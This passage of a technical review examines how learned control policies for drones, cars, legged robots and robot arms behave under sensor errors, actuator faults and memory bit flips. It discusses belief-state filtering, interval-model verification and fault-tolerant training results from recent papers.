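The estimated risk can depend heavily on whether lighting is assumed to stay constant during a run or vary from step to step. Watson and colleagues calculated the probability that an aircraft guided by TaxiNet strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps, assuming that it starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9. The worst-case probability was 0.030 in constant bright light and 0.551 in constant darkness. When they pooled the images, which amounts to drawing the lighting anew at each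 step, it was 0.307. If the lighting instead stayed constant within each run, with one run in ten in darkness and the rest in bright light, the overall probability would be at most about 0.08.

When sensor errors come and go, the state has to include the sensor's condition, just as it has to include a broken motor. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car that follows another. A Markov chain switches detection on and off, and Gaussian noise disturbs the measurements. The paper derives a condition under which the mean squared tracking error stays below a bound M. By Markov's inequality, the error then exceeds c at any one moment with probability at most M/c², which is a weaker guarantee than a bound on the probability of failure over a whole horizon. The controller's settings also depend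 on the sensor's condition, so using it requires knowing whether detection is working.

The switching probabilities can be estimated from measured data. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reviews models fitted to the differences between real sensor data and ground truth, which predict each error from the previous one.

The identity also fails if the policy has memory, even if the errors are independent, because an old misreading can still influence the agent several steps later. Even the hovering drone's agent has memory in this sense, since it receives its previous action as an input, and that action depended on the previous reading. Its loop is a Markov chain only if the state includes the previous action. For an agent that uses the last five readings, the state must include all five, and for a recurrent network it must include the whole internal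 memory.

Memory complicates the analysis but can improve the agent. *Learning Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2025) trained a walking robot whose model combines sensor readings over time. At twice the normal sensor noise, it kept roughly three quarters of its terrain score, while a transformer network kept 40 per cent. The two designs differ in more than memory, and the transformer scored much lower even without noise, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of memory.

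### Belief states and filters

The ideal memory is a *belief state*, a list b(s) of the probabilities of all possible true states, given every reading and action so far. After the agent takes action a and receives reading o, it updates the list:

b_new(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum over all earlier states s gives the predicted probability of each new state s′. Multiplying by O(o | s′) then gives more weight to states that make the reading o more likely. The sign ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 1. This update is called *filtering*.

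Suppose the agent on the ledge is certain the robot is at cell 1 and tells it to step up. The motor doubles one step in five, so the robot should be at cell 2 with probability 0.8 and cell 3 with probability 0.2. The sensor then reads 3, which happens with probability 0.1 at cell 2 and 0.9 at cell 3. Multiplying these probabilities gives weights of 0.08 for cell 2 and 0.18 for cell 3, so the probability that the robot is at cell 2 is 0.08/0.26, or 31 per cent. The memoryless agent trusts the reading and steps down, with a 6 per cent chance of an immediate fall. An agent that kept a belief state could step up instead.

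For a linear system with Gaussian noise, the belief is always Gaussian, so the *Kalman filter* needs to store only its mean and covariance. Some versions of the filter handle sensors that sometimes return no reading. In general, planning with beliefs takes a lot of computation. A robot that can be in any of ten cells has only ten states, but even if it rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, it can hold 92,378 different beliefs, and the designer has to find a good action for each. Verifying the control loop also requires tracking the belief alongside the true state.

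Errors in the disturbance model also cause errors in the filter's estimates. Suppose a pedestrian is present with probability 0.5, and the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame in ten but never raises a false alarm. After five empty frames, a filter that assumes independent misses puts the probability of a pedestrian at 0.00001. If the misses are in fact fully correlated, the correct probability is 0.09, about nine thousand times higher.

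Many agents use a small memory instead of computing exact beliefs. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) studies how far the probabilities O(o | s) can differ from their assumed values before the expected reward of such an agent's policy drops by more than a set amount.

### A deliberately pessimistic model of a camera

All these calculations need O(o | s), which for a camera has to be estimated from data. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds a model that accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate. In its example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle, and at each step a detector either reports the obstacle or reports nothing. When the detector reports the obstacle, a fixed rule chooses no braking, light braking or full braking based on the distance and speed; otherwise the car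 does not brake. A run fails if the car comes within five metres of the obstacle. The braking rule is hand-written rather than learned, but the averaged-policy identity would still apply because the rule has no memory.

One way to measure a detector's reliability is to divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and count how often the detector succeeds in each. The success rate in a bin is only an estimate, so it is replaced with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a range that contains the true average rate with at least a chosen confidence. All the intervals have to be right at the same time, so with 20 bins, an overall confidence of 95 per cent requires 99.75 per cent for each interval, which splits the permitted 5 per cent error equally among them. If the detector succeeds in all 100 images of a bin, the interval runs from 0.935 to 1, compared with 0.964 to 1 if that interval only needed 95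 per cent confidence.

This covers the average rate in a bin, but a detector usually does better at the near end than at the far end. Cleaveland and colleagues estimate the difference by *logistic regression*, which fits an S-shaped curve of detection probability against distance to the whole dataset. They widen the interval at both ends by the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values within the bin. In their first study, which used an artificial detector with known probabilities, the detection probability falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres. The interval for a bin covering those ten metres must be widened by 0.24 at each end, while a one-metre bin in the middle needs only about 0.025. However, narrower bins contain fewer images, so their intervals are wider to begin with.

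The result is an interval MDP of the detector. They combine it with a model of the car, which has separate lists for a detection and a miss, each giving every cell of distance and speed that the car could reach next. A list can contain several cells because distance and speed are rounded. A model-checking program then finds the lowest and highest probabilities of safety consistent with the combined model. A later section explains this calculation.

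Their theorem states that the true probability of safety lies between these two values with at least the chosen confidence. It assumes that the fitted curve does not understate how much the detection probability varies within any bin. They say this assumption largely held in their case studies, but they have no general argument for it.

They then tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, with the detection network YOLO11 and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To collect perception data, they had the car make 500 approaches at 6 metres per second from about 210 metres away, which gave 181,000 data points. To estimate the true failure rate, they ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres at 20 metres per second. It crashed 330 times, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the crash probability is 0.62 to 0.70. The braking system performed badly, but the aim was to find out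 whether the model predicted its failure rate correctly.

| Model of the detector | Artificial detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Widened intervals | Range contained the true value at every bin width | Range contained the true value at every bin width |
| Intervals without widening | Correct only for very narrow bins | Correct only for narrow bins |
| Measured rates, no intervals | Similar, with smaller ranges | Never correct |
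| Confidence band of the fitted curve | Almost identical to the exact model | Wrong for narrow bins |

The fitted curve did well on the artificial detector because that detector's probabilities, unlike YOLO11's, follow exactly such a curve. The widened intervals contained the true value every time, but that alone is a weak test because a range from 0 to 1 would also pass. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges are quite conservative when the bins are wide. With the artificial detector, 70 per cent of the widening was enough.

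Correlation between images is probably the weak point. The Clopper–Pearson formula assumes independent data, but each approach supplied about 360 successive images of the same car, which contain less information than 360 unrelated ones. The model also assumes that the chance of a miss depends only on the distance. The intervals allow for some correlation, because the model checker can pick a different probability from the interval at each step. If the interval for a miss is 0.05 to 0.2, the result covers any detector whose chance of a miss stays in that range regardless of earlier detections or misses, but not one whose chance rises to 0.9 after a miss. Within that range, the probability of five misses in a row is at most 0.2^5, or about 0.0003.

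### When the surroundings change

A model built from daytime images may not hold at night. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) therefore check whether the model still applies in new surroundings. They build an interval MDP in a similar way, but for a network that estimates a position instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, and they omit the widening within cells. They then collect data in the new surroundings. For each cell, they calculate which error probabilities are plausible given the new data and what share of these lies inside the old intervals. They use the median share over all cells as their confidence that the model still holds.

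In a simulated task, an agent had to reach a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. In unchanged surroundings, it succeeded in all 1,000 runs, and the check's confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four repetitions. When the researchers added a constant bias of 2.45 units or more to the estimates, success fell to 51 per cent or less and the confidence dropped to zero. The check separated the two groups perfectly, but the researchers had left out all smaller biases, the cases in which an engineer would most need the check, because they could not classify them clearly.

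Their theorem also requires the probability that *all* cells conform at once, which the median does not measure. With only 50 independent cells at 0.78 each, that probability would be 0.000004. The reported figure is better read as a score for detecting change than as a confidence in the guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on how coarse the model is. For the same agent, reducing the cell width from one unit to 0.75 raised the guaranteed chance of success from 0.036 to 0.695. However, confidence that the model applied fell from 0.46 to 0.31, because narrower intervals are easier to fall outside.

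Peper and colleagues also verified a reinforcement learning agent that drives a toy car up a hill and reads its position from noisy images. The guaranteed probability of reaching the top within 200 steps was 0.9991. This figure holds for starting points such as position 0.2 at the maximum speed of 0.07 per step, from which the car needs only a few steps to reach the goal at 0.45. Even for this simple task, the model used for verification had about 23,000 transitions, and they name scale as the method's most obvious limitation.

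*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) verifies a controller without estimating error probabilities. It trains a network to generate the images that a camera might produce in each state, and checks the controller against every image the network can generate. Only the starting state is treated as random. Because the proof covers any sequence of these images, it also covers errors that persist, a guarantee that neither of the interval models provides. But it assumes that every real image is close to one the network can generate, and the images are greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels. Sampling the starting states weakens the guarantee less. If all 2,000 sampled states pass, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.97 at 95 per cent confidence. The section on training under a safety limit discusses how agents cope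 with worst-case observation errors in general.

### The parking agent that stood still

*Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, by Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, tests what a trained agent does when its readings become almost useless. The agent parks a simulated Audi in CARLA, using 61 distance measurements from a lidar (a laser scanner), and succeeds in 96 per cent of attempts. The paper examines three moments in successful runs when a wrong move could cause a collision. For each, it defines two dangerous commands, such as accelerating hard to the left between two parked cars, and uses Marabou, a program for verifying neural networks, to check whether the agent would give them.

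With clean readings, the agent never gave the dangerous command. The researchers then added Gaussian noise, or replaced some of the measurements with random values as rain might, and repeated each test 1,000 times. Moderate noise misled the agent into giving the dangerous command in 11 per cent of cases in the example with the parked cars. With stronger noise, dangerous commands became rarer again in almost every test because the agent more often left the car standing. The share of cases in which it did so kept rising under heavy Gaussian noise but levelled off at around half with random values.

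Nobody had trained the agent to stop when its readings were poor. Bellotti and colleagues suggest that the penalties for collisions taught it to move only when that was safe. The data also fit a less reassuring explanation, that the agent stayed still by chance. Strong Gaussian noise pushes many readings outside the range that occurred in training, where the network's output is largely arbitrary.

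Each test covers a single decision in a recorded situation, so the percentages are not failure probabilities for a whole parking manoeuvre. The agent receives the last five scans at each decision. In a real run, four of the five noisy scans would therefore be in its input again at the next decision, and its mistakes would tend to persist.

A car that stays still cannot park, but it can hand control back to the driver, as the researchers propose. Under strong noise, the agent behaves almost like the constant policy of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, which ignores its readings. Staying still is safe in a car park, but a drone in the air has no equivalent action, and a car that stopped in a motorway lane would create a new danger. A machine needs a way to detect bad readings if it is to stop only when they occur. A later section covers monitors that perform this task.

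## Actuator faults

The parking agent could at least stop when its readings failed, because its brakes still worked. With an actuator fault, the agent may choose the right action but have the machine do something else. Some faults last for a single command, and others are permanent. Permanent faults are much rarer, but they can account for most of the risk. They are also harder to train for, because the machine often has no sensor that detects them.

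### A model of faulty actions

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a fault model as a function f that gives, for each action a, a probability distribution over *sequences* of actions. If the agent chooses a, then f(a)(w) is the probability that the machine executes the sequence w within that time step. The sequence can contain several actions or none, and ε stands for the empty one. They give two examples:

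Dropped action: f(a)(ε) = p and f(a)(a) = 1 − p

Sticky action: f(a)(aa) = p and f(a)(a) = 1 − p

The robot on the ledge had a sticky motor with p = 0.2. To get the Markov chain of the closed loop, let E(s, w) be the state that results when the machine executes w in state s. If the policy π always chooses the same action in the same state, then

P_loop(s′ | s) = Σ f(π(s))(w)

where the sum runs over all sequences w for which E(s, w) = s′. This model has no sensor noise and no gusts, so all its randomness comes from the faults. It is also the basis of MOSAIC, an algorithm that a later section describes.

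A dropped action is modelled as the empty sequence ε, which leaves the state unchanged, so E(s, ε) = s. This suits the robot on the ledge, which stands still, but a falling drone would hang in mid-air for one step. Dropped actions of this kind only delay a run. The machine passes through the same states as it would without faults, so they cannot cause a failure that would not have happened anyway. If gravity is to act during a lost command, the modeller has to replace the empty sequence with an action such as "zero thrust".

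For motors with a continuous range of commands, a formula for the executed torque is more convenient. Here u is the torque the agent commands.

| Fault | What the joint does | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lost command | torque 0 with probability p, otherwise u | dropped message |
| Lost effectiveness | torque k·u, with k between 0 and 1 | worn or weakened motor |
| Bias | torque u + b | calibration error |
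| Saturation | torque u, up to a reduced limit ρ·u_max | overheating, weak battery |
| Limp joint | torque 0 at every step | power loss |
| Locked joint | angle stays fixed, whatever u is | jammed gears |

Lost effectiveness and saturation both describe a weak motor, but they affect its torque differently. Suppose a motor has half its normal strength and the agent commands 30 per cent of the normal maximum torque. The joint receives 15 per cent under lost effectiveness, but the full 30 per cent under saturation, where only the limit is halved. A motor with a halved limit seems healthy until the robot needs more than half the normal maximum, for instance when it stumbles. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (You, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) uses the reduced limit, while most of the other studies in this section multiply the torque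 by k.

The function f cannot represent a locked joint, because no substitute command has the same effect. The modeller has to change the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) directly.

Some faults are too severe for any policy to compensate for. Thrust grows with the square of motor speed, so the simulated Crazyflie, whose motors can reach 1.5 times their hovering speed, can produce at most 2.25 times the thrust it needs to hover. If all four motors drop below 44 per cent effectiveness, it will come down whatever the agent does.

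### Faults that pass and faults that stay

If faults strike independently at each step, the last two factors of the loop formula in the first section, added up over all executed actions ã, give new transition probabilities:

P_fault(s′ | s, a) = Σ C(ã | a) · P(s′ | s, ã)

When past actuator faults carry no information about future ones, the environment is still an ordinary MDP, with somewhat more random transitions. An agent that observes the state needs no memory to act well in it, and ordinary training in a simulator with these faults is enough.

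For a permanent fault, the extra entry in the state is a *health variable* h that is 1 while the motor works and 0 once it has broken. At each step, h changes from 1 to 0 with probability q, and it never changes back. The agent does not observe h, so its task is a partially observable MDP, as with a noisy sensor.

The two kinds of fault also affect the failure probability very differently. One example is a controller that runs for 10,000 steps and can survive three lost commands in a row but not four.

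| | Independent lost commands | Permanent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per step | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Expected number in 10,000 steps | 100 | 0.01 |
| Chance that it ends the run | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

If each command is lost independently with probability 0.01, four given consecutive commands are all lost with probability 0.01⁴. Such a series can begin at about 10,000 places in a 10,000-step run, so the probability that one occurs is about 0.0001. A permanent failure is ten thousand times rarer than a single lost command, but it is a hundred times more likely than such a series to end the run, because every later command is lost as well. A 10,000-step test would include about a hundred lost commands and probably no broken motor, so an engineer could easily conclude from it that the controller copes well with actuator faults.

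This result depends on the motor's assumed failure rate. At a hundred commands a second, one failure in a million steps means the motor lasts only 2.8 hours on average. The risks from motor failure and lost commands are equal when the motor lasts about 280 hours. The result also assumes that commands are lost independently. If one command in a hundred is still lost, but in bursts that last two steps on average, four consecutive losses are almost certain within 10,000 steps (probability 0.998), and lost commands become the greater danger.

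A temporary fault can have lasting effects. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms controlled by large networks that act on camera images and a written instruction. In one experiment, they locked a joint of a simulated arm for a number of steps and then released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the arm completed its task after the release, because the fault had taken it to states that the policy could not handle.

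For a permanent fault, the failure probability over k steps splits into parts:

P(failure) = (1 − q)^k · F₀ + Σ q · (1 − q)^(t−1) · F_t

Here F₀ is the failure probability if the motor lasts the whole run, F_t is the failure probability if it breaks at step t, and the sum runs from t = 1 to k. Better motors reduce q, while training for faults reduces F_t. In the example, F_t is practically 1, and an agent that survived nine out of ten motor failures would reduce the risk from 0.01 to about 0.001.

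### Inferring that a motor has broken

An agent can detect a broken motor only by comparing its commands with the motion that follows. Suppose it can see at each step whether the motor responded, and the fault rates are those in the table. After one command without a response, the probability that the motor has broken is only 0.0001, because a lost command is far more likely. The probability rises to 0.01 after two, 0.5 after three and 0.99 after four. But the controller cannot recover after the fourth, so it has to change its behaviour while the evidence is still uncertain, and it will sometimes do so when the motor is healthy.

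Real joints give more than yes-or-no evidence of a fault, since the agent can compare the size of each movement with the command. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) varied how many past observations they gave an agent that controls Kyon, a 68-kilogram four-legged robot, fifty times a second. Going from one observation to two gave the largest improvement, and longer histories added little. The change between two consecutive observations was apparently enough to reveal a complete loss of power.

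Subtler faults may take longer to identify, and some have no visible effect at first. For example, a faulty joint looks normal while the robot is not using it. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topology*, gave their agents 0.6 seconds of history but note that a finite history does not guarantee that the agent can identify the fault.

### How agents learn to cope with faults

The basic method is to give the simulated robot random faults during training. Wei and colleagues worked with the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with three joints in each leg. In 30 per cent of training episodes, they set the torque of one randomly chosen joint to zero for the whole episode. Gravina and colleagues instead weakened a joint at a random moment during the episode, so that their agent also practised handling the stumble that follows. Impaired joints at first kept 25 per cent of their torque, and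 the researchers weakened a joint further whenever the robot had followed its commands well enough with that joint impaired.

The fault rates used in training do not reflect how often real motors break. At one failure per million steps, only one in a thousand 1,000-step training episodes would contain a fault, which is too few to learn from. But an agent trained with frequent faults also learns to walk as if its own motors might be broken. In tests by You and colleagues on a healthy simulated robot, a standard network trained with faults never fell, but its error in following speed commands was about six times that of one trained without them.

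An agent can partly avoid this drawback if it can detect when a fault is present. The simulator records which joint is broken, and developers can train an estimator on that record. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that receives the last five observations of a Go2's legs and outputs a fault probability for each of the 12 joints. The walking policy receives these probabilities as extra inputs. In the paper's simulated example, the estimator found the broken joint within about 0.05 seconds. Gravina and colleagues use the simulator's record less directly. During training, a second network called the critic uses it to predict future rewards, and the agent learns to reproduce the critic's internal summary of the situation from its own recent observations.

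Another approach is to train a separate *expert* for each fault. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) trained experts for a healthy Go2, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg and two failed hind legs, and used a fault detector to choose between them. In simulation the experts earned more reward than a single network, with the largest advantage when two legs had failed and the robot had to drag itself along. This approach needs more training data, because each expert learns only from robots with its own fault. Turrisi and colleagues simulated more than 16,000 robots at once, about 4,096 for each condition. A robot with 12 joints has 66 possible pairs of broken joints, so training an expert for each pair at the same rate would take about 270,000 simulated robots. A wrong diagnosis also puts the robot under the control of an expert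 trained for a different condition.

A single policy can handle partial faults if it receives a *health* value between 0 and 1 for every joint. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) estimates these values from the last ten steps. On flat ground, a simulated Go2 with one to eight weakened joints earned an average reward of 12.4 after ordinary training, 18.2 after training with faults, and 36.1 when the policy also received the health estimates. The policy trained with faults but without the estimates also lacked the ten-step history, so some of the gain from 18.2 to 36.1 may come from memory alone.

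The fault in those Go2 tests was also milder than it sounds. The policy commands joint angles as offsets from a standing posture, and Zhang and colleagues simulate the fault by multiplying the offset by the health value. At a health value of zero, the motor still holds the joint in its standing position at full strength. The fault therefore resembles a locked joint, and the tests provide little evidence about a limp one, which gives way under the robot's weight.

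### What tests on legged robots have found

You et al. measured how much training with faults helps a robot stay upright. They used a simulated Unitree Go1 and weakened two joints at a time, reducing the torque limit to between zero and half its normal value. They trained on 44 of the 66 possible pairs and tested on the other 22. Policies trained only on healthy robots stayed upright in 57 to 70 per cent of episodes, depending on the network design. With faults in training, the range was 73 to 94 per cent. A standard network improved from 69 to 88 per cent, and a network whose structure follows the robot's limbs and trunk improved from 60 to 94 per cent. They did not test on hardware.

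Zhong and colleagues developed a fault-tolerant controller for a Go2 quadruped carrying an arm, which makes the robot top-heavy. The robot also has to lean its body to reach things. In simulation, they compared their controller with Robo-Duet, an earlier controller not designed to handle faults. With one limp joint, the robot survived at most 50 per cent of trials under Robo-Duet and failed at once when the joint was in the calf. Under the new controller, it survived between 67 per cent (a front calf) and 90 per cent (a hind hip). Much of this improvement came from the fault estimator. Average survival with the walking policy was 81 per cent with the estimator's output and 53 per cent without it.

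On the real robot, the task was to pick up an object from the ground and place it on a table. Zhong and colleagues ran 20 trials for each table height and type of fault. The robot stayed on its feet in this many:

| Table height | Weakened joint | Limp joint | Locked joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 75 cm | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| 90 cm | 19 | 16 | 14 |

These hardware tests are unusually thorough for this field, although they include no other controller for comparison. The locked joint is the most interesting case because the policy had trained on weakened joints (exclusively, according to the main text, but "primarily", according to an appendix). At 90 centimetres, it survived 14 of 20 trials and completed the task in 9. That result is compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent, so Zhong and colleagues are wrong to write that their framework "still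 guarantees a 70% survival rate" here. Even 20 survivals out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of 17 per cent.

Other hardware results are closer to demonstrations. Wei and colleagues compared several controllers on a real Go2 with a disabled calf joint, but made only two runs with each and reported the tracking errors from the longer run. Their simulations are more informative. With a limp hip joint, their network averaged a reward of 9.4, against 4.8 for a standard network. With a limp calf joint, the averages were 4.0 and 2.2, but results varied so much between runs and legs that the ranges overlap. Gravina and colleagues showed Kyon walking on flat ground after a knee lost power, and Turrisi and colleagues had a Go2 cross rocks on three legs. Neither group reports how often the real robot fell.

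Calf and knee faults were the hardest to handle in all three studies that compared joints in simulation. If a robot's knees are also the joints most likely to break, which is plausible because they carry much of the load, an average over joints makes the robot look safer than it is.

These survival rates estimate 1 − F_t for a mix of faults that the researchers chose. To calculate P(failure) as defined earlier in this report, an engineer also needs q for each joint and type of fault, which none of the studies estimates. The survival rates also depend on the time horizon. Gravina and colleagues followed each simulated robot for 20 seconds after the fault, but a robot that loses a motor far from its base may have to limp for an hour.

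### Faults outside the training set

Studies use the word "unseen" for very different tests. You et al. tested new pairs of joints, but the type of fault was the same as in training. A harder test is to break a joint that never failed in training. *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer* (2025) trained policies for a four-legged robot with a locked joint in the front right leg only. It reports that when the fault moved to other legs, the robot kept walking with the paper's own design, but soon fell in two cases out of three with RMA, a well-known method that adapts to recent motion.

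The most systematic evidence comes from robot arms. *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani et al., 2026) left a large pretrained policy unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a small network that corrects its commands. The training included locks of four of the arm's seven joints. With one of those four locked, the network raised the success rate in simulation from 42 to 87 per cent. The benefit carried over to a joint that had never failed in training, where success rose from 25 to 59 per cent, though the arm still failed in about four attempts out of ten.

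They also tried other kinds of fault on that joint, and compared their design with a conventional memory network of the same size.

| Fault in the untrained joint | No correction | Conventional memory | *CAPABLE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked from the start | 25% | 42% | 59% |
| Locked partway through | 50% | 62% | 72% |
| More friction | 41% | 52% | 64% |
| Lost effectiveness | 44% | 64% | 62% |
| Restricted range | 33% | 55% | 48% |

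The new design did better when the fault resembled a lock, with the joint moving much less than commanded. It had no advantage under partial effectiveness and did worse under restricted range, where the joint moves normally until it reaches a limit. An engineer who had tested only locks and friction would have picked the wrong design for a robot whose joints tend to lose range. On a real arm, Khoshnazar and colleagues recorded 24 successes in 30 trials with the new design, compared with 13 for the conventional network. Software held the joint still in these trials, so they did not include the effects of a jammed gear.

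Training against one disturbance can also fail to protect against another. Jo and colleagues found that locking one joint of a simulated arm reduced its success rate from 96.6 to 48.4 per cent, averaged over the seven joints. A version trained against action noise did no better, at 47.5 per cent. Nor did a geometric correction method, which reached 46.8 per cent even when given the exact joint that had locked.

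A success rate of zero is weak evidence that a robot cannot compensate for a fault. When Jo and colleagues locked the second joint of an arm, every method they tried failed every time, and they suggest that many tasks become physically impossible. Khoshnazar and colleagues locked the same joint on the same type of arm and report 56 per cent success on eight tasks from the same benchmark. However, the two set-ups differ, and the correction by Jo and colleagues can shift the hand but not turn it.

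An agent can sometimes cope with a new fault because the fault's effects are easy to see and a safe response is available. In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues trained an agent to keep a simulated submarine cooling loop below a temperature limit by switching heaters on and off. They varied the starting temperature and the tilt of the vessel during training. When they impaired a heat exchanger during a test run, the agent switched off more heaters. It did not have to identify the fault, because the temperature readings gave it enough information to respond, and it could reduce the load more simply than a walking robot with a failed knee could.

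All these methods also rely on the joint sensors to detect faults. If the sensor in a healthy knee freezes, its reading stops changing whatever the agent commands, just as it would if the knee had locked. An estimator trained only on actuator faults may then report a broken joint, and the policy may shift the robot's weight off a healthy leg. Zhang and colleagues leave combined sensor and actuator faults to future work.

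## Faults in the computer that runs the policy

A machine with perfect sensors and working motors can still act wrongly if the chip that runs its policy computes with corrupted numbers. *The Sun Doesn't Care About Your Flight Schedule* (Thompson, 2026) recounts how a flight-computer fault linked to solar radiation grounded Airbus A320 aircraft in 2025. Radiation can corrupt a neural network's memory in the same way, although the A320 computer did not run a learned policy.

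### How a stored number changes

When a particle flips a bit in memory, it usually doesn't damage the memory cell, so the error disappears once the computer writes the correct value again.

Low supply voltage causes errors that last longer. Engineers lower the voltage to save energy, and the weakest memory cells then fail first. *BERRY* (Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2023) explains that the resulting bit flips stay in the same places through repeated reading and writing, and that these places differ from chip to chip. Low voltage also slows the circuits that calculate, so the chip may store a result before it is complete. According to *CREATE*, this mostly affects the high bits, which take longest to compute. Manufacturing defects and ageing can leave a bit permanently stuck at 0 or 1.

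The standard model ignores most of this detail and has each bit flip independently with probability p, the *bit error rate*. It represents permanent defects as randomly chosen bits stuck at 0 or 1. A stuck bit changes a number only if the bit should have had the other value.

The damage depends on which bit flips and on the number format:

| Stored number | Bit that flips | Result |
|---|---|---|
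| 5, as an 8-bit integer | lowest | 4 |
| 5, as an 8-bit integer | highest | −123 |
| 0.5, in 32-bit floating point | lowest | 0.50000006 |
| 0.5, in 32-bit floating point | highest bit of the exponent | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

As an 8-bit integer, 5 is 00000101. The highest bit counts as −128, so flipping it gives 5 − 128 = −123. Floating point stores a number as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. For 0.5, the power is 2⁻¹, and flipping the highest bit of the exponent raises the exponent from −1 to 127, which gives 2¹²⁷.

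A network with 100,000 weights of 8 bits each has 800,000 bits. At a bit error rate of 0.00001, on average about eight bits are wrong, and one of them is the highest bit of its weight. The probability that every bit is correct is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003.

The bit error rate, p, is the share of bits that are wrong at one moment, not the number of errors per hour. If particles flip each bit λ times an hour and the computer reloads the weights every T hours, p rises from zero to about λT before each reload. Calculating a failure probability for a flight therefore requires λ and T, but most studies choose p directly. Its plausible values span many orders of magnitude. *FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) cites a usual requirement of less than 10⁻¹⁵ for conventional computers and measured rates above 10⁻² for memory at low voltage.

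### Flipping bits in navigation policies

Researchers study these faults by flipping bits in a simulated agent's network and observing how the agent behaves. They usually inject the faults in the network's software, which *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) describes as faster but less accurate than injecting them at a lower level.

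The first substantial study of faults in learned navigation was *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* by Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021). Their first agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal without entering a trap, and they repeated each experiment 1,000 times. A fault that corrupted a single decision hardly affected the success rate, because the agent could correct the mistake with its next moves. A bit flip that stayed in memory for the whole run lowered the success rate much more.

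Bits stuck at 1 were far more harmful than bits stuck at 0. Training still worked with 0.7 per cent of the network's bits stuck at 0, but failed with 0.2 per cent stuck at 1. The weights contained about seven 0s for every 1, so a bit stuck at 0 usually already had the right value, while a bit stuck at 1 was usually wrong and often turned a small weight into a large one.

The second agent flew a simulated drone through buildings using a front camera. Flips in the weights shortened its flights more than temporary flips in the network's intermediate results, and flips in the camera image had the least effect. Of the 16-bit number formats tested, with 4, 7 and 10 integer bits, the one with 4 was the most robust. A flip in its highest integer bit changes a value by 8, compared with 512 in the format with 10. An engineer can reduce the harm from a flip without overhead by choosing a format whose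 range is no wider than the weights need.

Faults during training matter when a drone keeps learning in flight. In the grid, the agent recovered from early bit flips, but late ones could ruin the policy unless training continued for longer. The researchers therefore made the agent explore more whenever its reward dropped by over 25 per cent within 50 episodes. With this change, nearly all temporary faults in the first 800 episodes became harmless.

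The FRL-FI study extended the experiments to agents that share what they learn. Each agent trains in its own surroundings and sends its weights to a server, which averages them and sends the results back. Once the server counts 12 agents equally, an error of 128 in one agent's weight changes the average by only about 11. An error in the server reaches every agent, and such errors did more harm in the tests. Wan and colleagues therefore saved a copy of the server's weights at regular intervals. An agent whose reward dropped received the saved copy, and the server reverted to that copy if more than half of the agents did worse.

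Groups of agents also coped better with faults than a single agent did. But the single agent had trained in only one environment, so its policy was weaker to begin with, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing.

### Training a drone to fly with faulty memory

BERRY deliberately accepts memory errors in return for lower energy use. It flips random bits during training so that the policy learns to work despite them. At each update, the algorithm calculates the direction that reduces the training error twice, once with the intact weights θ and once with a corrupted copy, and applies both to the intact weights:

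θ_new = θ − α · (Δ_intact + Δ_corrupted)

Here α is the step size. Including Δ_intact ensures that the policy also works on a chip without errors.

Wan and colleagues tested it on a simulated Crazyflie that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its network takes up 1.1 megabytes, or about 8.8 million bits. These are the average success rates over 500 random patterns of faulty bits:

| Bit error rate | Faulty bits | Ordinary training | BERRY |
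|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 880 | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.1% | 8,800 | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 1% | 88,000 | 33.0% | 74.8% |

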